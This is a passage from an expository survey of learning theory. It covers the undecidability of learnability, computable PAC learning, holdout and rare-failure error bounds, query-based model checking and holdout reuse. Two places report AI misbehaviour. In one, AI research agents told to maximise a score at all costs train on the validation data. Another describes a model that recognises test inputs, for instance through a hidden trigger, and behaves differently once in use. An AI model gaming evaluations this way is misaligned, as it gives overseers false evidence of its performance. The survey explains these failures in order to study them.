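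Their construction starts from satisfiability, the problem of finding values for $n$ yes-or-no variables that make a logical formula true. Each formula $\varphi$ gives one concept, and each input consists of a formula and a position $i$. If the input contains $\varphi$, the concept for $\varphi$ outputs the $i$-th bit of an encoded solution of $\varphi$. Otherwise it outputs 0. The VC dimension is 1, the same as for thresholds, because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If both inputs contain the same formula, only one concept can give either of them a label other than 0. If they contain different formulas, no concept outputs 1 on both.

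One example with the label 1 reveals $\varphi$. A procedure with unlimited time can then find the solution by trying all $2^n$ assignments, so it needs only a constant number of examples. A fast procedure can instead use about $n$ examples, which reveal most of the encoded solution, and copy that part. Blanc and colleagues prove that if satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, as many computer scientists believe, then there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that any procedure using at most $\gamma n$ examples needs exponential time. With a constant multiple of $\gamma n$ examples, a running time proportional to $n$ is possible. Under the weaker assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time, they also prove that there is a class for which no function of the VC dimension, however fast it grows, gives enough examples for a polynomial-time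 learner.

For other classes, extra examples do not help either. Cryptographers build pseudorandom functions so that no polynomial-time program can tell their outputs from coin flips, and a fast learner that predicted those outputs could tell them apart.

These limits apply only if the returned model must also run in polynomial time. Otherwise, a procedure could store the data and return a model that searches through all the possibilities each time it labels an example.

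## Whether a general test for learnability can exist

A class of functions with two labels is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A general test for learnability would therefore be a program that takes a description of a class and determines whether its VC dimension is finite. A short argument is enough to determine this for thresholds or intervals, but Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that no program gives the right answer for every class.

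"Undecidable" has two meanings in this literature. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program ever stops. A single statement is independent of a system of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, uses "undecidable" only for the first meaning and "independent" for the second. The distinction matters because a yes-or-no question about one class can never be undecidable in the first sense. A program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will answer it correctly.

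### From halting programs to learnable classes

A test can read only a finite description of a class. Caro therefore takes the functions' inputs to be the whole numbers from 0 upwards and describes a class by a program. Given $i$ and $n$, the program always stops and outputs the value of the $i$-th function at $n$.

Now let $M$ be any program that runs without input. For each sequence $a$ of 0s and 1s that contains only finitely many 1s, define

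$$h_a(n) = \begin{cases} a(n) & \text{if } M \text{ has not halted within } n \text{ steps,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and let $H_M$ be the class of all these functions. If $M$ halts after exactly $K$ steps, the functions can take any values on the inputs $0, \dots, K-1$ and are all 0 from $K$ onwards, so the VC dimension is $K$. If $M$ never halts, the class shatters every finite set and its VC dimension is infinite. Thus $H_M$ is learnable exactly when $M$ halts.

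We can write down the description of $H_M$ without knowing whether $M$ halts, because computing $h_a(n)$ only requires running $M$ for $n$ steps. Applying a test for learnability to this description would tell us whether $M$ halts. Since this works for every $M$, the test would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

For example, let $M$ go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not a sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that no such number exists, so $H_M$ is learnable if and only if the conjecture is false. Even then, $H_M$ could not be learned in practice. Computers have verified the conjecture up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, so $K$ would be above $10^{18}$, and by the lower bound that Hanneke states, learning to an error of 0.05 with $\delta = 0.01$ would take more than $10^{17}$ examples.

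In this construction the learnable classes are exactly the finite ones, and Caro leaves open whether the question stays undecidable for infinite classes. Adding all threshold functions to every $H_M$ shows that whether the VC dimension is finite does stay undecidable. Each class is then infinite, and its VC dimension is at most $K + 2$ if $M$ halts and infinite if it does not.

Deciding in general whether a concept class has finite VC dimension is harder than the halting problem. A search can confirm that the VC dimension is at least $d$ by finding a shattered set of that size, but no search can confirm an upper bound. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) places finiteness of the VC dimension at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable, so even a program that could look up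 the answer to every halting question could not decide it.

Sterkenburg also gives a more general argument. A program can describe a class of functions from a fixed list, such as the list of all intervals, by listing the positions of the class's members. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have the property or none do. So under any definition of learnability, no test exists for the classes described this way unless all of them are learnable or none are. Every class of intervals has VC dimension at most 2, so all are learnable under the ordinary definition, and a test can always answer "yes". If the learning procedure must be an algorithm that returns only members of the class, some classes of intervals are learnable and others are not, so no test can tell them apart.

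### A learnable class without a proof

Caro's second construction replaces the program $M$ with a formal system $F$, which is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can list all theorems. The construction numbers all pairs of theorems and defines $g_a(n)$ as $a(n)$ if one theorem in the $n$-th pair is the negation of the other, and as 0 if not. If $F$ is consistent, no such pair exists, so the class $G_F$ contains only the constant 0. If $F$ is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so infinitely many pairs consist of a theorem and its negation, and the VC dimension of $G_F$ is infinite.

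Hence $G_F$ is learnable exactly when $F$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if $F$ is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that $G_F$ is learnable. For example, if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, then a procedure that ignores its data and returns 0 learns $G_{\text{ZFC}}$ from no examples. ZFC cannot prove that the procedure learns this class, but a stronger system that proves the consistency of ZFC can.

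The same two constructions cover other models of learning. In online learning, the learner predicts one label at a time and an adversary then reveals the true one. One version requires a fixed limit on the number of mistakes, and another only requires the number to be finite. In the teacher-learner model, a teacher picks examples that single out the target. Under each model's criterion for learnability, the classes $H_M$ are learnable exactly when $M$ halts and the classes $G_F$ exactly when $F$ is consistent, so both kinds of undecidability carry over.

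Venkatraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma (2019) announced a similar theorem earlier, in *PAC-Learning Is Undecidable*, but their question concerns one learner and one target. Their learner is a randomised program that receives the target's code, draws examples, produces a model and checks whether the model's true error is small enough. They ask whether the check succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They suppose that some program can always answer this question, and use it to build a program that accepts its own code exactly when it does not accept it, which is a contradiction.

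However, the program they build need not be a learner as they defined it, because their learners always stop and this program may not. If a randomised program stops for every sequence of coin flips, it uses a bounded number of flips on each input, so another program can run through all the outcomes and add up the probabilities. The question is therefore decidable for such learners. The proof shows only that acceptance by arbitrary randomised programs is undecidable, and it establishes nothing about the VC dimension.

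### Learners that depend on the axioms of set theory

A better-known result appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) study a task they call EMX. The learner receives unlabelled points from an unknown distribution and must choose, from a given family of sets, one whose probability is close to the largest in the family. In the decisive case, the family consists of all finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, and the distribution has all its probability on countably many points, so some finite set has probability close to 1. Returning the sample itself does not work, because if a million points are equally likely, a sample of 100 has probability at most 0.0001.

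The task is easy on the whole numbers, because the learner can return every number up to the largest in the sample. A new draw exceeds all $m$ earlier ones with probability at most $1/(m+1)$, so the probability outside the returned set is at most $1/(m+1)$ on average.

This fails on the interval with the usual order, because infinitely many points lie below any positive number. But suppose the interval has the smallest uncountable size, as it does under the continuum hypothesis. The axiom of choice then provides another order, in which only countably many points precede any given point, and a numbered list of each point's predecessors. Let $x$ be the last sample point in this order, and let $y$ be the sample point with the highest number in the list for $x$. The learner returns $x$ and the list up to $y$, a finite set that contains the whole sample. Only two sample points determine this set,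 so the argument for whole numbers gives a miss of at most $2/(m+1)$.

If the interval has the next larger size, three points are enough, and so on. The problem is learnable exactly when the size of the interval is one of $\aleph_1, \aleph_2, \aleph_3, \dots$, the uncountable sizes in order. ZFC does not settle whether it is. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues conclude that no quantity like the VC dimension characterises learnability in this setting. For such a quantity, finitely many points and functions are enough to show each lower bound.

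The obvious objection is that no computer could run this learner, because it relies on an order of the real numbers that nobody has been able to write down. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg quotes, themselves attribute the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a learning function instead of a learning algorithm. Later researchers expected this type of independence to disappear if learners had to be computable.

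Sterkenburg shows that learnability can still be independent of ZFC, but that this independence is of a different kind. If ZFC settled the learnability of every class in an undecidable family, a program could test any class by searching through all proofs until it found the answer. No such test exists, so ZFC leaves infinitely many cases open, provided that it proves only true statements of arithmetic. These cases are statements about whole numbers and programs, which most scholars in the foundations of mathematics think are true or false whatever the axioms prove. Whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value is much more controversial. The claim that EMX has no dimension therefore depends on a philosophical position that is not needed to show that PAC learning is undecidable.

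Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, give a result closer to ordinary classification. They consider procedures that see only examples with the label 1, although their models' errors count on all inputs. Their class has VC dimension 2 and consists of the functions that are 1 only on a single input and the functions that are 1 only on a huge set $A$ and one extra input, the marker. When the sample comes from many points of $A$, a proper procedure has to guess the marker. A randomised procedure picks it at random from a long list, so it rarely picks any particular wrong one. A deterministic procedure has to derive its guess from the sample, and whether it can vary the guess enough depends on the size of $A$. If $A$ has size $\aleph_\omega$, the first size above all of $\aleph_1, \aleph_2, \dots$, ZFC does not settle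 whether it can. The impossibility half of the proof uses an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem, an idea the paper credits to the language model GPT-6-Pro.

On every smaller set of inputs, three combinatorial conditions determine whether a deterministic procedure exists, and this is provable in ZFC. These smaller sets include all countable ones, so they cover any input a computer can store.

### When the procedure must be an algorithm

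*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes Valiant's programme as an effort to find the boundary of what efficient programs can learn. Computable PAC learning, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the efficiency requirement. The learning procedure and every model it returns must be programs that always stop, but they may be arbitrarily slow. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) places this requirement midway between efficient learning and learning by arbitrary maps.

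Finite VC dimension is then no longer enough. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the function $h_i$ is 1 at the input $2i$, also 1 at $2i + 1$ if the $i$-th program halts when given its own number, and 0 everywhere else. The class of these functions has VC dimension 1. Suppose an algorithm learned it properly. Given a data set of many copies of $(2i, 1)$, the algorithm would have to return $h_i$, because no other function in the class fits. No such algorithm can exist, because evaluating the returned model at $2i + 1$ would reveal whether the $i$-th program halts. An improper algorithm can learn the class, since it can use the class of all functions with at most two 1s.

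In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues described another class of VC dimension 1, made up of functions $h_s$ where $h_s(x)$ is 1 if program $x$ halts on its own number within $s$ steps. They conjectured that improper learning does not help there either, and Sterkenburg proved it. Suppose an algorithm learned this class to some fixed accuracy from $m$ examples. By a computable version of the no-free-lunch argument, we could then compute, for any $2m$ inputs, a labelling on which the algorithm fails. No function in the class could produce this labelling, since the algorithm learns them all. But the recursion theorem, which lets programs refer to their own code, provides $2m$ programs that compute this labelling of their own numbers and halt exactly where it assigns a 1. For large enough $s$, the function $h_s$ therefore produces the labelling, which is a contradiction.

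The known characterisations for two labels are as follows.

| What the procedure must be | When it exists |
|---|---|
| Any map | The VC dimension is finite |
| An algorithm that may return any function | The effective VC dimension is finite |
| An algorithm that returns members of the class | The VC dimension is finite, and an algorithm comes ever closer to minimising training error as the data set grows |
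| The same, with a computable bound on the number of examples | The VC dimension is finite, and an algorithm minimises training error exactly |

The second and third conditions come from *Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023). The effective VC dimension is the smallest $k$ for which an algorithm can take any $k+1$ inputs and output a labelling of them that no function in the class produces. The ordinary VC dimension only requires that such labellings exist.

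Sterkenburg gave the last condition. An algorithm can minimise training error on $n$ examples by treating them as an equally weighted distribution, setting the tolerance below $1/n$, computing how many draws the learner needs, running the learner on every possible sample of that length, and keeping the model with the fewest mistakes. So if any computable function bounds the number of examples a learner needs, however fast that function grows, some other algorithm needs only polynomially many. But Delle Rose and colleagues constructed a class that an algorithm can learn properly only from a number of examples that no computable function bounds, so a user could never calculate how much data to collect.

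*On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) proves that a computable version of the Natarajan dimension characterises computable learnability when the number of labels is finite. The Natarajan dimension generalises the VC dimension to more than two labels.

### One test for all classes, or a proof for one

In practice, people facing a learning task choose from a library of classes already known to be learnable. Caro concludes that if all of these perform poorly, no generic method can enlarge the library, so each new candidate needs its own proof. This would matter most for a system that generated arbitrary programs as model classes and had to identify the learnable ones without human help.

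The theorems rule out a single test for all classes, but not a proof for a given class, just as the halting problem does not stop programmers from proving that a particular program terminates. The hard cases above encode questions about programs or proofs, unlike the classes in common use. Krapp and Wirth's theorem, for example, covers networks of any fixed architecture with the usual activation functions. A test may also exist for a restricted family of classes, as Venkatraman and colleagues suggest. Restrictions also help in Gold's related model, where no algorithm learns all computable functions from inputs and outputs, but Papazov and Flammarion prove that one learns all functions computable in polynomial time.

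Every finite class is learnable, so the useful question is how large its VC dimension is. A program can always compute it by trying all sets of inputs. For the 1,001 thresholds on a thousand points, the program checks 499,500 pairs, finds that the class shatters none of them, and stops, because any larger shattered set would contain a shattered pair. For an arbitrary table of 1,001 functions on a thousand points, the dimension can be as high as 9, and there are about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ sets of nine inputs.

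Probably no general method is faster than exhaustive search, which takes time of about $|X|^{\log_2 |H|}$, more than polynomial but less than exponential in the size of the table. Caro cites a 2017 result of Manurangsi and Rubinstein that even approximating the VC dimension takes nearly this long if satisfiability takes exponential time for randomised algorithms. The problem is harder when a compact circuit describes the class, as it would for a neural network, because the table is then exponentially large. Schaefer proved in 1999 that this version is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, which makes it, as far as anyone knows, much harder than the NP-complete problems.

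An upper bound is much easier to compute than the exact value. For a network, one upper bound is the number of bits that store its parameters.

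## Checking a single model with fresh examples and queries

No program can determine for every class whether it is learnable, but measuring a single trained model's error rate is fairly easy. It takes a few thousand labelled examples not used in training, called a holdout set, whatever class the model comes from. A tester who can also choose inputs and see the model's outputs can sometimes determine exactly which function the model computes.

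### The holdout guarantee

Let $h$ be the model and $T$ a holdout set of $m$ independent examples from $D$. Training did not use $T$, so we can treat $h$ as a fixed function when we test it on $T$. Testing it on one example is like tossing a coin that shows "wrong" with probability $L_D(h)$, and the measured error $L_T(h)$ is the share of tosses that show "wrong". *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this argument and Hoeffding's inequality to derive the guarantee for trained networks.

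The inequality itself has a short proof, which Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, uses as the pattern for a whole family of bounds. Let $\Delta = L_D(h) - L_T(h)$ be the amount by which the test flatters the model, and let $\lambda$ be any positive number. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of $e^{\lambda\Delta}$ is a product of $m$ factors, one per example. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8m^2)}$, since a single example contributes either 0 or $1/m$ to the measured error. Markov's inequality then gives

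$$\Pr[\Delta \ge \epsilon] \le e^{-\lambda\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\Delta}] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8m) - \lambda\epsilon}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4m\epsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so the probability of a gap larger than $\epsilon$ either way is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. This is no more than $\delta$ once

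$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $3.689/0.0008$, or 4,612 examples after rounding up. If a model mislabels 461 of them, its measured error is 10.0 per cent, and the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that its true error lies between 8 and 12 per cent. Halving the margin to 0.01 takes four times as many examples, 18,445. Keeping the margin at 0.02 but reducing the chance of a misleading holdout set from one in twenty to one in a thousand takes only about twice as many, 9,502.

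The size of the class does not appear in the formula because the holdout set only has to be representative for one function. For the network with one million 16-bit parameters, uniform convergence over all the functions it could represent would take about 13.9 billion examples by the union bound, with the same margin and confidence.

Gorriz warns that the guarantee does not cover the examples used for training. It also covers only the model's own error. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that is wrong 15 per cent of the time, which may be excellent or very poor for its class.

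### Failures that should almost never happen

A margin of 0.02 is of little use if the failure should be very rare. If a model passes all 4,612 tests, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality shows only that its failure rate is below 1.8 per cent.

A direct calculation does much better. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability of $m$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^m$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the largest $p$ for which this probability is still at least 0.05, and it equals

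$$1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

For 4,612 clean tests the limit is 0.065 per cent, about 28 times lower than Hoeffding's. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) explains the difference. Hoeffding's margin always shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, whereas a bound suited to rare events, such as Chernoff's, shrinks almost in proportion to the number itself. The paper's example is a language model that occasionally gives a ridiculous answer. Showing that the rate of such answers is below 0.00052 takes fewer than 10,000 samples with Chernoff's bound. With Hoeffding's inequality it would take about 5.5 million, even if every answer were sensible.

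The calculation extends to cases where some tests fail. If $k$ of $m$ fail, the upper limit is the largest $p$ for which $k$ or fewer failures have probability at least 0.05. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) attributes this rule, binomial tail inversion, to Langford. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies it to the rate at which a system leaves the set of states computed for it.

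| Failures seen | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00/m$ | 3.00 million |
| 1 | $4.74/m$ | 4.74 million |
| 2 | $6.30/m$ | 6.30 million |
| 3 | $7.75/m$ | 7.75 million |

Certifying a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and somebody has to judge the outcome of each. To have a good chance of passing, the model also has to fail considerably less often than that. A model that fails once in two million uses passes only 22 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in ten million passes 74 per cent of the time.

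The tester must fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose a tester plans to accept a model after three million tests with no failures but, if one test fails, continues to 4.74 million and accepts the model if there are no more failures. Each row of the table is valid by itself, but with two chances to pass, a model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million passes 7.6 per cent of the time, not 5.

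Random tests are also slow to find a fault at a single input. If all thousand inputs are equally likely, a tester needs 2,995 random examples for a 95 per cent chance of drawing 777, the input on which the altered copy of $h_{412}$ wrongly answers 0. Asking the model about every input takes a thousand queries and is certain to find the fault.

### Exact checking with chosen queries

A tester who knows that the model belongs to a certain class often needs far fewer queries. Suppose the model is some threshold on the inputs 1 to 1,000, and the supplier states that it is $h_{412}$. The tester asks for the labels of 411 and 412. The answers 0 and 1 rule out every other threshold, so the tester has proved with two queries that the model is $h_{412}$ on all thousand inputs, with no chance of error and without assuming anything about the distribution of inputs.

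A witness set for a member $c$ of a class $C$ is a set $W$ of inputs such that no other member of $C$ agrees with $c$ on all of $W$. The size of the smallest witness set is the minimum number of queries needed to confirm $c$. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not reduce this number, because the tester can predict every answer if the model is $c$. The queries made in that case form a fixed set, and the tester would also accept any other member of $C$ that agreed with $c$ on that set.

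The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest witness set for the member that is hardest to confirm:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min\{|W| : W \text{ is a witness set for } c \text{ in } C\}.$$

The name "teaching dimension" comes from *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992), which used it for a different purpose. There, a teacher picks labelled examples so that any learner that fits them must arrive at the target. Goldman and Kearns also point out that finding an unknown member of the class by queries takes at least as many queries as the teaching dimension, because the answers must rule out every other member. For the 1,001 thresholds, repeated halving finds the right one in ten queries, while confirming it takes two.

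Boxes are also easy to check. On a grid in $d$ dimensions with whole-number coordinates, $2 + 2d$ queries are enough to confirm any box. Two opposite corners must have the label 1, which shows that the box is at least as large as stated, and one point just outside each of the $2d$ faces must have the label 0, which shows that it is no larger. In ten dimensions that is 22 queries, even on a grid with 100 values per dimension, which has $10^{20}$ points.

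One simple class on $N$ inputs consists of the all-zero function, called the empty concept, and the $N$ functions that assign 1 to exactly one input, called single points. Its VC dimension is 1, because no member assigns 1 to two inputs, and it is as easy to learn as thresholds. A procedure that returns the empty concept whenever that concept fits the data needs only 59 examples for $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, regardless of $N$.

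Confirming that a model is a particular single point takes one query, at that point, but confirming that it is the empty concept takes all $N$, because a query at one input excludes only the single point at that input. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) state this result in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* as the fact that the only teaching set for the empty concept is the whole domain. Random spot checks barely help. With $N = 1{,}000$, a tester who queries 950 different inputs at random has only a 95 per cent chance of detecting that a supposedly empty model is actually a single point. A class that is easy to learn can therefore require a query at every input to check exactly, because learning tolerates a small error while an exact check has to exclude every alternative, including those that differ from the right function on one input in a million.

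The VC dimension can also be larger than the number of queries needed to confirm a function. Goldman and Kearns describe a class of $n$ functions in which the $i$-th function labels the $i$-th of $n$ inputs 1 and the others 0, and its labels on $\log_2 n$ further inputs are the binary digits of $i$. For $n = 1{,}024$, the class shatters the ten further inputs, so its VC dimension is 10, but a single query at input $i$ confirms function $i$.

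A small VC dimension guarantees that some members are easy to confirm. Moran and colleagues proved that every finite class $C$ of VC dimension $d$ has a member with a witness set of size $O(d2^d \log\log|C|)$, and later work replaced this with a bound that depends only on $d$. In the single-point class, the easy members are the single points.

Some models of teaching need fewer examples because they assume more about the learner. For example, if the teacher and learner agree that the empty concept is the default whenever no example has the label 1, the teacher can convey it without showing all $N$ inputs. *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2023) studies learners that choose the most probable concept given the examples, and bounds the number of examples for the best such learner by the VC dimension. These savings rely on a cooperative learner's preferences, so they do not carry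 over to checking. A tester cannot rule out a faulty model just because it would be a less natural choice.

No finite set of queries can exactly check a threshold over all the rational numbers, because another threshold always fits between the target and the nearest query. Two queries are therefore enough only on a discrete grid. Finding the smallest witness set is NP-hard even when the class is given as an explicit table, although a greedy search finds one whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

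Most importantly, the two-query check works only if the tester already knows that the model is in the class. The altered copy of $h_{412}$ gives the expected answers at 411 and 412, so it passes the check even though it is not a threshold. To rule out all such alterations, the tester would have to add to the class every copy of $h_{412}$ that is wrong on exactly one input, and confirming $h_{412}$ would then take all thousand queries. Similarly, confirming a network requires querying every input if its architecture can represent every one-input alteration of the function it is supposed to compute.

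### Using the same holdout set again

Most testers rely on random examples, and many reuse them. This does little harm if they fix all the models in advance. By the union bound, 13,246 examples are enough to measure 1,000 models to within 0.02 simultaneously, less than three times the number needed for one model. But an engineer who sees the first model's score usually changes the next model because of it. The next model then depends on the holdout set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

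Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and chose the labels by coin flips, so no model could be right more than half the time. They held out half of the examples. Their simulated analyst computed each attribute's correlation with the label and kept the attributes whose correlations had the same sign and were at least modest in both the training and holdout data. It then predicted labels by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The vote was right on more than 63 per cent of the holdout examples. That accuracy was off by more than nine times the margin of 1.4 percentage points that 10,000 examples would give for a model fixed in advance.

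One remedy is to restrict what the analyst learns about the holdout set. With the Thresholdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, the analyst can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. When the analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's error, the algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout data, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the training value, which the analyst already has. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The proof uses differential privacy, a property of randomised algorithms whose output hardly depends on any single example. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square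 of that size. In the experiment on noise, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although with settings less strict than the proof requires.

Another remedy limits the length of the answers. If a model depends on the holdout set only through one of $M$ possible sequences of answers, then at most $M$ models could have resulted, and the union bound gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

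In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard for machine learning competitions along these lines. It publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the team's previous best. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduce the answer to one bit, "improved" or "not improved". With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can come about in at most $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, ways. For 5,000 holdout examples and 95 per cent overall confidence, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. The margin grows slowly because it depends on $M$ only through the logarithm of $M$.

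Competitors can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a participant holds $M$ accounts, on the order of $M/\epsilon^3$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the Ladder to keep the error within $\epsilon$.

### How much reuse matters in practice

Most research groups use none of these remedies. The test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has only 50,000 images, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) counts hundreds of published results on it. In principle, a few well-chosen queries are enough to overfit such a set substantially.

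The evidence suggests that reusing test sets has rarely inflated scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by repeating the original procedures. Each percentage point gained on an old set corresponded to more than one point on the new set, whereas later gains should have shrunk on the new sets if years of reuse had inflated the scores. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where a public ranking uses one test set repeatedly and the final ranking uses another only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

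Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of this tuning with 36,000 trained models on five image and language tasks. In each run they drew a new split of the data, trained 30 models with random settings (such as step size and number of steps), and compared the model that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the two had the same test accuracy in 48 per cent of runs, nearly always because they were the same model. For 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and task in their main results, the average advantage from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when all models had this advantage, but comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is unfair.

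This is roughly what theory predicts. The 30 settings were random and did not depend on earlier scores, so the union bound applies. With 10,000 test examples, it raises the margin only from 1.4 percentage points to 1.9. The experiment is less reassuring about a long search in which every step depends on the previous score.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why even such searches do little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that competing models make largely the same predictions, so a thousand models amount to far fewer separate attempts. A large number of possible labels also makes a test set harder to exploit. Bertran and colleagues add that successful strategies have short descriptions. They let AI research agents based on the language model Claude search for good models on eight data sets. They then gave a fresh agent, which had no access to the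 validation data, a summary of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). The fresh agent came close to the original performance in 38 of 41 cases. Few strategies fit into such a short summary, so it can carry little information about the validation set.

The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Many then trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on untouched data. The reassuring results therefore come from people and programs that were trying to find good models, and they don't guarantee that a validation score is reliable when someone sets out to maximise it.

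### A changed distribution

Even an unused holdout set measures error only under the distribution it came from. When the target is $h_{450}$, a holdout test of $h_{412}$ on evenly distributed inputs does not show that the error rises from 3.8 to 51.9 per cent if half of the later inputs are the number 430. The error can change by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here the distance is 0.4995 and the error rises by 0.481, which is close to the maximum.

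Small changes in how people collect data can also affect accuracy. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a shift in the distribution, partly by ruling out other explanations. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* concedes that some forms of overfitting would show up only on a new test set drawn from exactly the old distribution, and nobody has such a set. A tester who suspects a shift can use separate statistical tests for changes in the inputs, or collect and label a new holdout set.

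### A model that recognises the test

The last failure occurs when a model distinguishes test inputs from the inputs it receives in use and responds differently to them. A hidden trigger can cause this, and so can any regular difference between the two kinds of input, such as the format of the questions. This is an extreme case of a changed distribution. If some feature always distinguishes test inputs from later ones, no input can occur in both settings, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. The model may then make no errors on the holdout set and have any error rate in use. A larger holdout set does not help, because Hoeffding's inequality then only guarantees a more precise estimate of the model's error rate on test inputs.

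## Checking the learning procedure instead of one model

A holdout set measures the error of one trained model. Researchers who propose a new training method usually also claim that it will produce good models from other data sets. Luo and Barber give the example "Logistic regression performs well on this problem", which is a claim about a procedure, though the usual evidence for it is the holdout error of a single model. They prove that such a claim can be impossible to confirm even when the model's error is easy to measure.

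### Model risk and procedure risk

Risk extends true error to losses other than 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Let $\hat f_n$ be the model that procedure $A$ returns given $n$ random examples. The model's risk $L_D(\hat f_n)$ is its average loss on a new example, and the procedure's risk $R_{D,n}(A)$ is, as before, the average of $L_D(\hat f_n)$ over data sets and seeds.

The smallest-threshold rule has a risk of about 0.14 with six evenly distributed examples and the target $h_{450}$. But 21 per cent of data sets lead to a model with an error of 0.038 or less, and 12 per cent lead to one with an error above 0.3.

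The two risks can differ much more. Suppose a procedure runs the smallest-threshold rule on 1,000 examples and counts those labelled 1. If the count is odd, it swaps 0 and 1 in all the model's answers. Nearly every model it returns has an error below 0.01 or above 0.99, each about half the time, so the procedure's risk is 0.5. A few thousand holdout examples are enough to recognise a good model from this procedure, but they don't show that it may well return a model with an error above 0.99 on the next data set.

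Someone who only wants to use the model can ignore the procedure's risk. Someone who recommends the method to others cannot.

### Tests that run the procedure without reading it

Modern training programs are usually too complicated to analyse mathematically, so a tester has to run them and look at the results. Luo and Barber call this a black-box test. The tester has $N$ independent examples from $D$ and wants to know how well the procedure does when it trains on $n$ examples. The tester cannot inspect the procedure's code but can run the procedure for any finite number of rounds. In each round, the tester chooses a data set and a seed, runs the procedure and receives a model, which the tester can examine in full. The data set can be a subsample of the real examples, a simulation or anything else, and the choice can depend on all earlier rounds.

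Cross-validation is the most common black-box test. The tester divides the $N$ examples into $K$ equal blocks $S_1, \dots, S_K$, trains a model $\hat f^{(k)}$ on everything outside block $k$, measures its error on that block, and averages:

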